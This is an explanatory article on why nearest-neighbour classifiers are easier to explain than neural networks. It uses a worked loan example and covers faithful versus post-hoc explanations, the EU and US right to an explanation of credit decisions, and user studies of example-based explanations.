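# Why nearest-neighbour classifiers are easy to explain but less accurate, and why neural networks resist explanation of individual decisions

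## What does it mean to explain a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to one of several classes. Banks use classifiers to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who probably won't, and hospitals use them to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. The program receives each case as a list of features, which are measured properties such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a word. Developers build the classifier from training examples, which are past cases whose class they already know. They usually judge it by its test accuracy, the share of cases kept out of training that it classifies correctly.

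A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) keeps its training examples and gives a new case the majority class of the k examples closest to it. It measures closeness with a distance formula, which reduces the differences between two cases to one number, for instance the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each feature. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by connection strengths (weights), adds up the results and outputs a number that depends on the sum. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, of which there may be thousands or many billions, until the network's answers fit the training examples.

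Measuring a classifier's test accuracy requires only its answers and the correct ones. Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that anyone who also asks for an explanation must want something beyond accuracy, such as fairness or a chance to contest the result.

Different people also want different kinds of explanation. A regulator asking how a bank's model treats self-employed applicants needs an account of the whole model, while an applicant asking why the bank turned her down needs an account of one decision. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) calls these global and local interpretability. An account of one decision can be much shorter, but it may hold only for that case and very similar ones.

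Explanations also differ in where they come from. With a transparent model, a person can follow the model's computation, and that computation is the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model has made its decision. Lipton notes that this lets developers keep an opaque model and its predictive performance. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should instead build transparent models for high-stakes decisions, and disputes that doing so must reduce accuracy.

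### Faithful and convincing explanations

Rudin mainly worries that post-hoc explanations may be untrue. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the decision, but people can find one convincing for other reasons, for example because it is short or fits what they already believe. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model learns to imitate explanations that human players gave. The second model's explanations may therefore be plausible but have little to do with why the first model chose its actions. People also give plausible but misleading explanations. Lipton cites journalists and social scientists who found that talk of "leadership" or "originality" in admissions decisions often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

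A faithful explanation can sound absurd. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model, also discussed by Lipton, that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A faithful explanation of such a patient's low score would have to mention the asthma, and any doctor would object to it. That objection is useful, because a hospital that relied on the score to decide who needed urgent care would withhold the treatment that had kept these patients alive. The case also shows that a faithful explanation describes how the model works, which may differ from how the world works.

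An explanation can predict a model's answers well and still be wrong about how the model reached them. Rudin gives the example of models that predict re-arrest after release from prison. Most of these models use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a second model built to mimic one of them could reproduce many of its answers with a rule about race, which the original model did not use. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted its own model, with race as one of the features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders could not check this by inspecting the model itself.

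Rudin also argues more generally that a post-hoc explanation matching the original model everywhere would be an equivalent model, making the original unnecessary. Any real explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a reader can't tell whether her own case is among them. This is a strong objection to using a second model to approximate the whole of the original. It has less force against a narrow statement about one case, such as "with smaller debts you would have got the loan", because anyone with access to the classifier can check it by changing the figure and running the classifier again.

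### Three senses of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three meanings of "transparent". k-NN does not have as clear an advantage in all three senses as its reputation suggests.

The strictest sense is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation behind the answer in a reasonable time. Whether this is possible depends as much on the model's size as on its type. Take a k-NN classifier with fifty stored loans and three features: income, debts and late payments. A clerk with a pocket calculator could work out the fifty distances, sort them and count the votes. With a million stored loans, the same procedure means squaring three million differences, which nobody could do by hand. A small neural network with the same three features and a single layer of 100 inner units needs only about 400 multiplications. The clerk could finish those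 in an afternoon and still have no idea why the answer was no. Lipton similarly points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact network, even though trees and rules are usually considered clear.

Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, parameter and calculation in the model should have an intuitive explanation, even if nobody can hold them all in mind at once. k-NN does well on this test when its features are understandable. Its main parts are the stored examples, and a stored loan is a record that a loan officer can read, with a known outcome. Any model whose features are anonymous codes or elaborate statistical constructions fails Lipton's test. Neural networks meet the requirement only in part. They tend to work on raw or lightly processed features, so their inputs often mean something to a person, which Lipton counts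 as an advantage over simpler models that need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well. But their weights and inner units have no labels and match no concept a loan officer would use.

Lipton's remaining sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at one solution. k-NN has almost no training stage, and the same examples, k and distance measure always yield the same classifier. Neural networks are the least transparent of the three in this sense. Lipton wrote in 2016 that researchers did not understand how the training methods worked and could not guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) adds that deep models have no unique solution. Two training runs that start from different random weights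 end with different weights, so what someone learns from inspecting the first network may not hold for the second.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) separates these senses less than Lipton does. It treats them as levels, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and labelled each method with its main kind of transparency. They put decision trees under simulatability and k-NN under algorithmic transparency, a term they define somewhat differently from Lipton. By that classification, people cannot grasp a k-NN model as a whole. Its reputation for being easy to explain comes from single decisions, where a few stored cases can represent the entire calculation.

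### Four forms of explanation

Suppose a bank's classifier refuses a loan to a woman who earns 30,000 euros a year, owes 12,000 and made two late payments last year. If she asks why, the bank could answer in four ways.

| Form | What the applicant might receive |
|---|---|
| Similar cases | The records of the five past borrowers most like her, four of whom defaulted |
| Feature scores | Debts: 0.5 towards refusal. Late payments: 0.3 towards refusal. Income: 0.2 towards approval |
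| Counterfactual | "With debts of 8,000 euros instead of 12,000, you would have got the loan" |
| Internal computation | The steps that led from her figures to the refusal |

An example-based explanation shows the applicant similar cases. If the classifier is k-NN, the votes of those five borrowers decided her case, so the explanation is faithful, though limited. The bank could show similar cases for a neural network too. Lipton describes a method, which Caruana and colleagues suggested in 1999, of finding the training examples that produce the activity most similar to hers in the network's inner layers. The applicant would see the same kind of list, but it would be a post-hoc explanation, because the network didn't decide her case by a vote among those borrowers.

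Feature scores, or feature attributions, look most like the reasons people give each other. Calculating them for an opaque model requires a separate method. Lipton mentions one from Ribeiro and colleagues, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near a single case and reports that model's weights.

A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant can act on it, and the bank can verify it by running the classifier again. It does not explain why debts matter, and several counterfactuals may be true at once, since a higher income might also have been enough. A change can also reverse the decision without making the borrower better able to repay. Lipton points out that people can improve the debt ratio in their credit score by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before.

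An account of the classifier's internal computation is the closest to the full truth about its decision. For k-NN, this account is a table of distances and a count of votes. For a network, it would have to describe what the inner units responded to and how their outputs combined to produce a refusal. A complete list of the network's multiplications would be perfectly faithful, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

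### Who is owed reasons

Whether the applicant can demand any of this depends on where she lives. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Academics argued for years over whether this gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that it does, as *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, explains. The case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

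According to the SmarterArticles blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the court requires a company to describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied. Providing the algorithm or describing every computational step is not enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. In an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further by letting borrowers, since 20 November 2026, request a clear explanation of a credit assessment, human intervention and a review even if automated processing is only part of the assessment.

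The EU's AI Act also entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" if they consider that a decision based on a high-risk AI system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights (*Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). Systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk unless their purpose is to detect fraud, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already grants the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence where it does.

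The right to an explanation under the EU's AI Act applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not postpone Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe notes that dates the amendment does not address still stand. The amendment did postpone the rules that classify a credit scorer as high-risk. Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), those rules apply from 2 December 2027, and the Act will cover systems that private lenders already use by then only if the design later changes significantly. The right is therefore formally in force, but it is doubtful whether a refused borrower could use it against a credit scorer in service today. The GDPR may also change, since *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among the laws covered by the Commission's amendment package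 of November 2025.

American lenders have a more specific duty to send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit. The notice must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, according to Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice*, a consumer guide updated in October 2026. These reasons resemble feature scores without the numbers. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports a lawsuit of 29 October over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's removal or narrowing of three protections in Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending.

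Accurate reasons can still leave out what matters. *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A notice that truthfully names rental history may therefore conceal the real problem. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will go further by requiring banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's definition of financial services also includes loan servicing and debt collection.

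None of these laws mentions similar cases as a way to explain a refusal. A bank would have difficulty using them because the neighbours are other customers, whose data may be protected. Under the 2025 ruling, a company that believes an explanation would expose protected data about third parties must give the material to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

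## How does a nearest-neighbour classifier decide, and why is its decision easy to explain?

According to Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022), the idea behind k-NN is so natural that its early history is almost untraceable, and people in different fields keep reinventing it. Physicists who study chaotic systems, for example, introduced it in the 1980s as the "method of analogs".

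*Discriminatory Analysis* (Fix and Hodges, 1951) gave the first formal statement of the nearest-neighbour method. The best-known technique of the time, the linear discriminant function, assumed that the features in each class followed a bell-shaped distribution and varied in the same way. Fix and Hodges wanted a procedure without these assumptions. They first considered counting the examples of each class in a small region around the new case. But a region that is too small holds too few examples for a reliable count, and one that is too large includes examples that have little to do with the new case. They therefore suggested fixing the number of examples, k, and expanding the region until it contains that many. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a bound on the method's error rate when examples are plentiful.

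### From stored cases to a vote

Suppose a bank has records of five past borrowers, and a new applicant has an income of 40 and debts of 10, both in thousands of euros.

| Borrower | Income | Debt | Outcome | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 9 | Repaid | 2.2 |
| B | 38 | 12 | Repaid | 2.8 |
| C | 49 | 10 | Defaulted | 9 |
| D | 30 | 10 | Defaulted | 10 |
| E | 60 | 5 | Repaid | 20.6 |

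Before the applicant arrives, all the bank does is store the five records. FNN, a nearest-neighbour package for the programming language R, does not produce a model for the user to save. According to Carnegie Mellon University's notes, there is little to store besides the data.

When the application comes in, the classifier measures how far it is from each stored record. The usual formula is the Euclidean distance, which for two cases x and y with p features is:

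d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₚ − yₚ)²]

Borrower A earned 2 more than the applicant and owed 1 less, so the distance is √(2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.2. Other distance formulas may give different neighbours.

The classifier then sorts the distances and keeps the k smallest. With k = 3, these are the distances to A, B and C. Finally, it counts their outcomes. Two of the three repaid, so it predicts that the applicant will repay.

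An odd k prevents a tied vote between two classes, but two borrowers may still be equally far away and tie for the last place among the k nearest. If C had earned 50 instead of 49, C and D would have tied for third place, though choosing either would have given the same result because both defaulted. When the choice could change the result, the classifier needs a rule for handling ties. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) uses an "optimistic" rule, under which the positive class wins if any valid choice of the k nearest cases would give it a majority.

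Fix and Hodges compared the neighbours from each class as a share of all the examples of that class, rather than taking a plain majority, so that a common class would not win merely because the bank has more records of it. In the example, two of the three borrowers who repaid are among the neighbours (67%), and so is one of the two who defaulted (50%). Their rule also includes a constant that reflects how serious the two possible mistakes are. With the constant set at 1, the bank would approve the loan. If it considered a bad loan twice as serious as a wrongly refused one, it would set the constant at 2 and refuse, because 67% is less than twice 50%. The neighbours would be the same either way, so a full explanation has to include the voting rule.

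### Choosing k and weighting the votes

If k is 1, the prediction in the example depends only on borrower A, so one unusual or mistaken record can determine the answer. If k is 5, every stored borrower votes on every application, so all applicants get the same prediction by 3 votes to 2. Useful values lie in between. A larger k averages out more of the chance variation in individual outcomes, but it also includes cases that are less like the new one. The best k usually grows with the number of stored cases, because a larger database can contain more close neighbours.

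The bank can't choose k by testing the classifier on the same records it uses to make predictions, because each record is its own nearest neighbour, so k = 1 would get all five borrowers right. If the bank instead leaves out each borrower's record when predicting that borrower's outcome, k = 1 is right only about A and B. Carnegie Mellon University's notes describe this procedure, called leave-one-out cross-validation, and a quicker version that leaves out a fifth or a tenth of the data at a time.

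Many versions of k-NN also give closer neighbours more weight. The score for a class is then the total weight of the neighbours in that class divided by the total weight of all k neighbours. If each weight is 1 divided by the distance, A, B and C get weights of about 0.45, 0.35 and 0.11. The score for repayment rises from 67% to 88% because C, the only defaulter, is much farther away than A and B.

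Dudani (1976), in *The Distance-Weighted k-Nearest-Neighbor Rule*, proposed weights that fall in a straight line from 1 for the nearest neighbour to 0 for the kth. In the example, this leaves C with no vote and gives repayment a score of 100%. Listing all three neighbours without their weights as the explanation would then be misleading, because only two counted. A later modification by Macleod and colleagues gives the last neighbour half a vote.

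Dudani reported that weighting the neighbours' votes produced fewer errors than equal votes on an artificial dataset. But according to *A unified weighting framework for evaluating nearest neighbour classification* (Lenz, Bollaert and Cornelis, 2023), Bailey and Jain later showed that he had counted every tied vote as an error, and that the advantage disappeared once ties were resolved. Lenz and colleagues compared weighting schemes on 85 real-life datasets. k-NN did best with weights that depended on both a neighbour's distance and its rank (closest, second closest, etc.), though weights based on distance alone did about as well. Weighting therefore seems worthwhile, and it makes decisions only slightly harder to explain when k is small, since a person can check three weights with a calculator.

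### Why the explanation is exact

The bank can explain its prediction by showing the applicant the records of A, B and C, their distances and the count of 2 to 1, which are the intermediate results of the calculation. Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere does not apply, because there is no second model whose output could differ from the first's. The explanation also takes no extra work to produce. FNN, for instance, returns the neighbours and their distances with each classification.

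A proof by Barceló and colleagues suggests an even shorter explanation, which needs only the two borrowers nearest the applicant, A at a distance of 2.2 and B at 2.8. With k = 3, their two matching votes are already a majority. Borrower C also votes, but the prediction would be the same with any other borrower in third place.

The explanation has two limits. First, the three records don't prove that D and E are farther away. The applicant would have to trust the bank on this, but an auditor with access to the whole file could check it.

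Second, searches of large databases often use shortcuts to avoid measuring every distance. One is the k-d tree, which repeatedly divides the stored cases in half, using one feature at a time. The quickest search checks only the group the new case falls into, so it can miss a closer case just across a dividing line. More careful searches guarantee the true neighbours but take longer. If the bank used the quick version, its explanation would still be faithful, because the records it showed would be the ones used in the vote. However, the bank could no longer claim that they were the most similar borrowers on file.

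### What a person can do with the explanation

A loan officer can open the neighbours' files. Suppose she finds that borrower B stopped paying after a year and that a relative cleared the debt. She might argue that B should count as a default. If the bank agrees, it can correct the record without retraining anything, and the vote becomes 2 to 1 against the applicant. The applicant can also challenge a neighbour, for example by arguing that C defaulted because of an illness and is a poor guide to her own prospects.

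The officer can also work out what would happen if the bank deleted a record.

| Record deleted | Three nearest remaining | Repaid – defaulted | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 1 – 2 | Will default |
| B | A, C, D | 1 – 2 | Will default |
| C | A, B, D | 2 – 1 | Will repay |
| D | A, B, C | 2 – 1 | Will repay |
| E | A, B, C | 2 – 1 | Will repay |

The prediction depends on A and B, and losing either would reverse it. That is a good reason to check those two files first.

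Adding a record is just as predictable. Lyu and Peng (2026) state the general rule in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*. Once there are at least k stored cases, a new one affects the answer only if it is among the k nearest, and it then replaces the farthest of the previous k. A new defaulter would get a vote only by being closer than C, and would replace C, leaving the count at 2 to 1 for repayment. Two new defaulters could reverse the prediction, but only if both were closer than B.

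This rule makes it possible to measure the influence of every record in a large database. Lyu and Peng calculate each record's Shapley value, which is the average change in the quality of a prediction when that record joins each possible subset of the other records. Low values can help to find mislabelled data. For most kinds of model, the exact calculation would require retraining the model on every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added record. For k-NN, most subsets share the same few neighbours, so Lyu and Peng can handle them together. With five neighbours and 100,000 artificial records, their method took 8.5 seconds per prediction. They tested it on a version of k-NN that predicts a number instead of a class, but they show that it works for classification too.

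A close vote, such as 2 to 1, is a reason to be cautious about a prediction, and so is a large distance to the neighbours. For example, a second applicant has an income of 100 and debts of 50. Her nearest neighbours are E, C and A, and the vote is again 2 to 1 for repayment. But the closest of them is 60 away, and none of these borrowers has much in common with her. A percentage score would be the same for both applicants. Lenz and colleagues discuss this problem in a related method, fuzzy nearest neighbours, whose class scores always add up to one even when the new case resembles none of the stored ones. An officer who sees the distances would know to set the prediction aside and look at the application herself.

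### Precedent, case-based reasoning and memory

This kind of explanation is appealing partly because professionals already reason in a similar way. Judges justify decisions by citing earlier cases with similar facts, and doctors compare a patient with others they have treated. But lawyers can argue that a precedent does not apply because the two cases differ in some important respect. k-NN has no such step, because the distance formula fixes in advance how much each difference counts. Someone who disagrees has to challenge the formula or persuade a person to overrule the result.

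Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting solutions to old ones, leaves more room for judgement than k-NN. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes four steps: retrieve the most similar past cases, reuse their solution, revise it where necessary, and retain what was learned for future problems. k-NN performs the first two by finding neighbours and taking their majority class. A bank could add the other two by letting an officer revise the prediction and by storing the applicant's record once her loan's outcome is known.

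Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) report in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that case-based reasoning has become popular in fields that must justify their results, such as medicine. They attribute this to its similarity to human thinking, and cite user studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other explanations.

Psychologists have evidence that people classify partly by remembered examples. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed this in their context theory in 1978. The main rival theories held that people compare new items with a summary of a category, such as its typical member. Medin and Schaffer taught volunteers to sort figures into two categories using four features, each with two possible values. One figure shared three features with the typical member of its category, and another shared only two. If people relied on a summary, the first should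 have been easier to learn. But the second figure closely resembled two other members of its own category and none of the other, while the first closely resembled one member of its own category and two of the other. The volunteers made fewer errors with the second figure, as the context theory predicted.

Robert Nosofsky extended the theory in 1986 as the generalised context model. In its usual form, the similarity between two items falls exponentially with the distance between them, and people can pay more attention to some features than to others when judging that distance. The probability of choosing a category is the new item's total similarity to the remembered members of that category, divided by its total similarity to all the remembered items. This is close to a weighted k-NN in which every stored case votes. If similarity falls by about 10% with each unit of distance, the model gives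 the bank's applicant a 68% chance of being classified as someone who will repay. Exponential weights are also used in k-NN itself, and Lenz and colleagues note that Zavrel took them from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work.

A k-NN classifier is easier to audit than a loan officer who relies on experience, because it can output the neighbours behind every decision. People usually can't list the memories that led them to a judgement, even if they judge by comparing new cases with remembered examples. Psychologists still disagree about how far people rely on examples and how far on summaries or rules.

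### How decision trees and linear models explain the same decision

k-NN is not the only classifier whose own calculation can serve as an explanation. A decision tree asks a series of questions about the features and gives a prediction at the end of each path. The simplest useful tree for the bank's data asks one question: "Is the income at least 34?" If the answer is yes, it predicts repayment. This is correct for four of the five borrowers, all except C. The new applicant earns 40, so the tree predicts that she will repay, and the whole explanation is "your income is at least 34".

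A linear model for the bank could subtract twice the debt from the income and predict repayment if the result is more than 12. This also gets everyone except C right, and no linear model could classify all five correctly. The applicant scores 40 − 20 = 20 and passes by 8 points. She can see how much each feature contributed, and that with the same income she would have failed with debts of 14 or more.

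Both explanations are as exact as the list of neighbours, and in some ways more useful. They show which features mattered, and because the same rule applies to every applicant, a regulator can examine the bank's whole policy. They are also short if the model is small, and the bank can disclose them without revealing anything about other customers.

However, the rule does not show the evidence behind it. A different one-question tree could test whether the debt is below 9.5. It would also classify four of the five borrowers correctly, all except B, but it would predict that the new applicant will default. If she were told only "your debt is not below 9.5", she could not tell how little data supports the rule, or that an equally accurate rule predicts that she will not default. With k-NN, she would see the actual borrowers and their outcomes, though she would still have to work out whether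 her income or her debt made her resemble them.

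## How well do the neighbours work as an explanation?

Which borrowers count as the applicant's neighbours depends partly on the units in the bank's records. In the earlier calculation, the bank recorded both income and debt in thousands of euros. If it had recorded debt in hundreds instead, the applicant's income would still be 40, but her debts would appear as 100, and every difference in debt would count ten times as much.

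| Borrower | Outcome | Distance with debt in thousands | Distance with debt in hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repaid | 2.2 | 10.2 |
| B | Repaid | 2.8 | 20.1 |
| C | Defaulted | 9 | 9 |
| D | Defaulted | 10 | 10 |
| E | Repaid | 20.6 | 53.9 |

With k = 3, the nearest borrowers are now C, D and A, and the classifier predicts by 2 votes to 1 that the applicant will default, although nobody's finances have changed. C and D owe exactly what she owes, so the new unit doesn't change their distances from her, but it moves B out of the nearest three. The bank could show her the records of C, D and A, and the explanation would be as faithful as before, but she would have no way of seeing that the choice of unit had decided her case.

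The usual remedy is to standardise the features. The bank divides each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies among the stored cases, so that the units cancel out. In this example, standardising makes A, B and C the nearest neighbours again, and the classifier again predicts repayment.

However, the scale now depends on every record in the file. Suppose the bank deletes borrower E, who has by far the lowest debt. Debts vary much less among the remaining four borrowers, so each difference in debt counts for more. D replaces B among the three nearest, and the prediction changes to default. Without standardisation, deleting E made no difference. E was never one of the applicant's neighbours, so someone who looked only at her neighbours would not see that this record affected the prediction.

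Standardising also treats all features as equally important, which is itself a judgement. A bank might have good reasons to give late payments more weight than income. Its choice of weights affects every applicant, but the explanations they receive don't mention it.

### Explaining the distance

People who see similar examples may also guess the wrong reason for the similarity. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may assume that the colour matters when the model relies on the shape.

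If the bank uses the Euclidean distance, it can prevent this kind of mistake with little extra work. The squared distance is a sum with one term for each feature, so the bank can report how much each feature contributed. With debt in thousands, the squared distance between the applicant and borrower A is 5, of which income contributes 4 and debt 1. With debt in hundreds, it is 104, of which debt contributes 100. A loan officer who saw the second breakdown would probably ask why debt counted for so much.

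Some distances can't be split up so easily, because a neural network or another opaque model calculates them. Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, approximate such a distance with a simpler formula that holds only near the two cases being compared. In one example, they compare "A man is playing a harp" with "A man is playing a keyboard". The formula adds to the distance for each word that appears in only one sentence, then subtracts an amount for the replacement of "harp" with "keyboard". They presume it subtracts this amount because harps and keyboards are both musical instruments.

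They also suggest showing people other pairs with the same relationship. If a model rates two patients as similar, a doctor could look at other pairs that it rates as equally similar. If these pairs share diseases but differ in social background, the model's rating probably depends on the diseases.

Both methods are post-hoc explanations, and the simpler formula can be wrong. A k-NN classifier with an opaque distance could still list exactly which cases voted, but any explanation of why those cases were the nearest would be approximate.

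### When the cases have many features

The bank's applicant has only two numbers to compare with each neighbour's. Barceló and colleagues argue that neighbours can be impractical as an explanation when each case has hundreds or thousands of features and nobody knows which matter. A doctor given the records of five similar patients, each with 300 test results, would have to read 1,500 numbers to find what the patients had in common.

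Even with only a few features, a neighbour can explain a decision poorly if it differs greatly from the case being decided. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, borrow a solution from property valuers, who price a house by starting from the known price of a similar one and adjusting it for each difference. A valuer might add $70,000 for an extra thousand square feet and subtract $30,000 for a lower building grade. Fixed adjustments become unreliable when the houses are very different, because a second extra thousand square feet may add less than the first.

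Their method therefore turns the known house into the new one in small steps, ideally changing one feature at a time, and tracks how the model's estimate changes at each step. In user studies, people were more accurate with these steps than with unadjusted examples or fixed adjustments. However, the houses in between are imaginary, so nobody can check their prices against real sales.

### Finding the features that matter

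Barceló and colleagues prefer to explain k-NN through features, and they study two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values in a given case guarantee the prediction, so that every possible case with the same values on those features gets the same prediction. A counterfactual is a case that gets a different prediction, ideally one close to the original case.

The bank's classifier shows how much these can add. With both features in thousands and k = 3, the applicant's debt of 10 is a sufficient reason by itself. The classifier would predict repayment whatever she earned, even if she earned nothing. The two defaulters, C and D, have incomes on either side of A's and B's, so at this level of debt they can never both be among the three nearest. A loan officer who knew this would conclude that the classifier was unfit for use, but could not see the problem from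 the records of A, B and C.

A counterfactual is just as informative. At her current income, the applicant would have to owe more than 57,500 euros before the prediction changed to default.

For a case with more features, Barceló and colleagues use a classifier with k = 1 to tell handwritten 4s from 9s in images of 784 black or white pixels. The classifier correctly labels one image as a 4, and its nearest neighbour is another 4. That neighbour doesn't show which pixels kept the image from being labelled a 9, but the closest counterfactual does. Changing just 13 pixels turns the label into a 9, and those pixels lie where the two digits differ in structure. A counterfactual would be more valuable for a patient with 784 test results, because a person can't take those in at a glance like a picture of a 4.

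These explanations take much more computation to find than a list of neighbours. Barceló and colleagues proved how difficult the search is for three distances: the Euclidean distance, the Manhattan distance (the sum of the differences on each feature) and the Hamming distance (the number of yes-or-no features on which two cases differ). In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data. "Hard" means all known methods take exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no method can avoid this.

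| Task | Euclidean | Manhattan | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the closest counterfactual | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 | Easy for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The Euclidean distance is easier to work with because the boundary between two stored cases, where points are equally far from both, is a straight line or, with more features, a flat surface. The region where the classifier predicts repayment therefore consists of pieces with flat sides, which standard optimisation methods can search quickly. The boundaries bend under the Manhattan distance, so this approach no longer works. Even with the Euclidean distance, the number of pieces rises steeply with k, so a quick search is more realistic when k is 1 or 3 than when it is 25.

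The result for the Hamming distance implies that, with k = 3 or more, it can be hard to find out whether the classifier gives every input the same answer. An auditor who had every stored record and knew the exact voting rule might still be unable to establish whether the bank would refuse anyone.

Where checking is easy, a program can find a short sufficient reason by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one at a time, leaving out each one that the guarantee doesn't depend on. No more features can be dropped from the result, but a different set may be smaller. In one example from Barceló and colleagues, the first two features together are a sufficient reason that cannot be shortened, and so is the third feature alone.

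The hard cases are often manageable in practice. Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers, programs that efficiently search enormous numbers of combinations. On a 2020 laptop, they could explain decisions based on hundreds of features and around a thousand stored cases in under two minutes. However, they tested only k = 1, and with far fewer records than the million a bank may have.

The easy explanation of a k-NN decision therefore shows only which cases voted. Finding the features that mattered requires a separate and sometimes very slow calculation, as it does for a neural network. But when the calculation succeeds, its answer is exact.

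### Do similar examples help people judge an answer?

An exact explanation can still be of little use to the person who receives it. Researchers have tested whether similar examples help people notice a classifier's mistakes, but the classifier usually wasn't k-NN. The results therefore show how people use similar examples, but they don't directly measure how well the neighbours explain a k-NN decision.

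Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users to judge whether a neural network had labelled photos correctly. Every user saw the photo, the network's answer and its confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap of the pixels that counted most towards the answer, and others saw the three most similar training photos. One group of users judged photos from ImageNet, a collection covering 1,000 categories of objects and animals, and another judged dog breeds. The network was wrong about two thirds of the photos, half of which the researchers had altered slightly to fool it.

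| Share of correct judgements | Confidence score only | With a heatmap | With three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all photos | 72.4% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| Dogs, all photos | 61.7% | 60.6% | 57.2% |
| Dogs, unaltered photos, network right | 75.1% | 77.9% | 79.6% |
| Dogs, unaltered photos, network wrong | 41.7% | 39.5% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, neighbours helped people see that an answer was wrong. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, for example, the neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photo lacked. But dog breeds can look so alike that most lay users could not see the difference, so three similar dogs seemed to them to confirm the answer. Users who saw neighbours accepted 73% of the network's answers on unaltered dog photos, while users who saw only the confidence score accepted 67%.

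Accepting more answers is a good strategy if the network is usually right. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results for unaltered dog photos to match how often the network is right in practice, people shown neighbours did best, judging 82.9% of answers correctly, compared with 81.1% for accepting or rejecting answers automatically by their confidence score. So the same explanation can improve people's average accuracy and make them worse at catching errors. The second effect matters more for a bank or hospital that employs people mainly to catch errors.

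The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts on ImageNet. The six who saw neighbours were right 77% of the time and the five who saw heatmaps were right 68% of the time, but these groups are too small to prove much.

The way the researchers chose the neighbours probably contributed to the poor results on dogs. They measured similarity in one of the network's inner layers and took examples only from the class the network predicted. If the network confused two breeds, all three photos that users saw were of the wrong breed. A real k-NN classifier shows all its nearest cases, including any from other classes.

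A later trial supports this explanation. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 60 users a network's answer and five photos of birds. When all five photos showed the species the network had named, users judged 54.6% of the answers correctly. They judged 64.6% correctly when they saw one photo from each of the five species the network considered most likely. In an earlier trial with the same collection of bird photos, users who saw only the predicted species had accepted 81.5% of the wrong answers.

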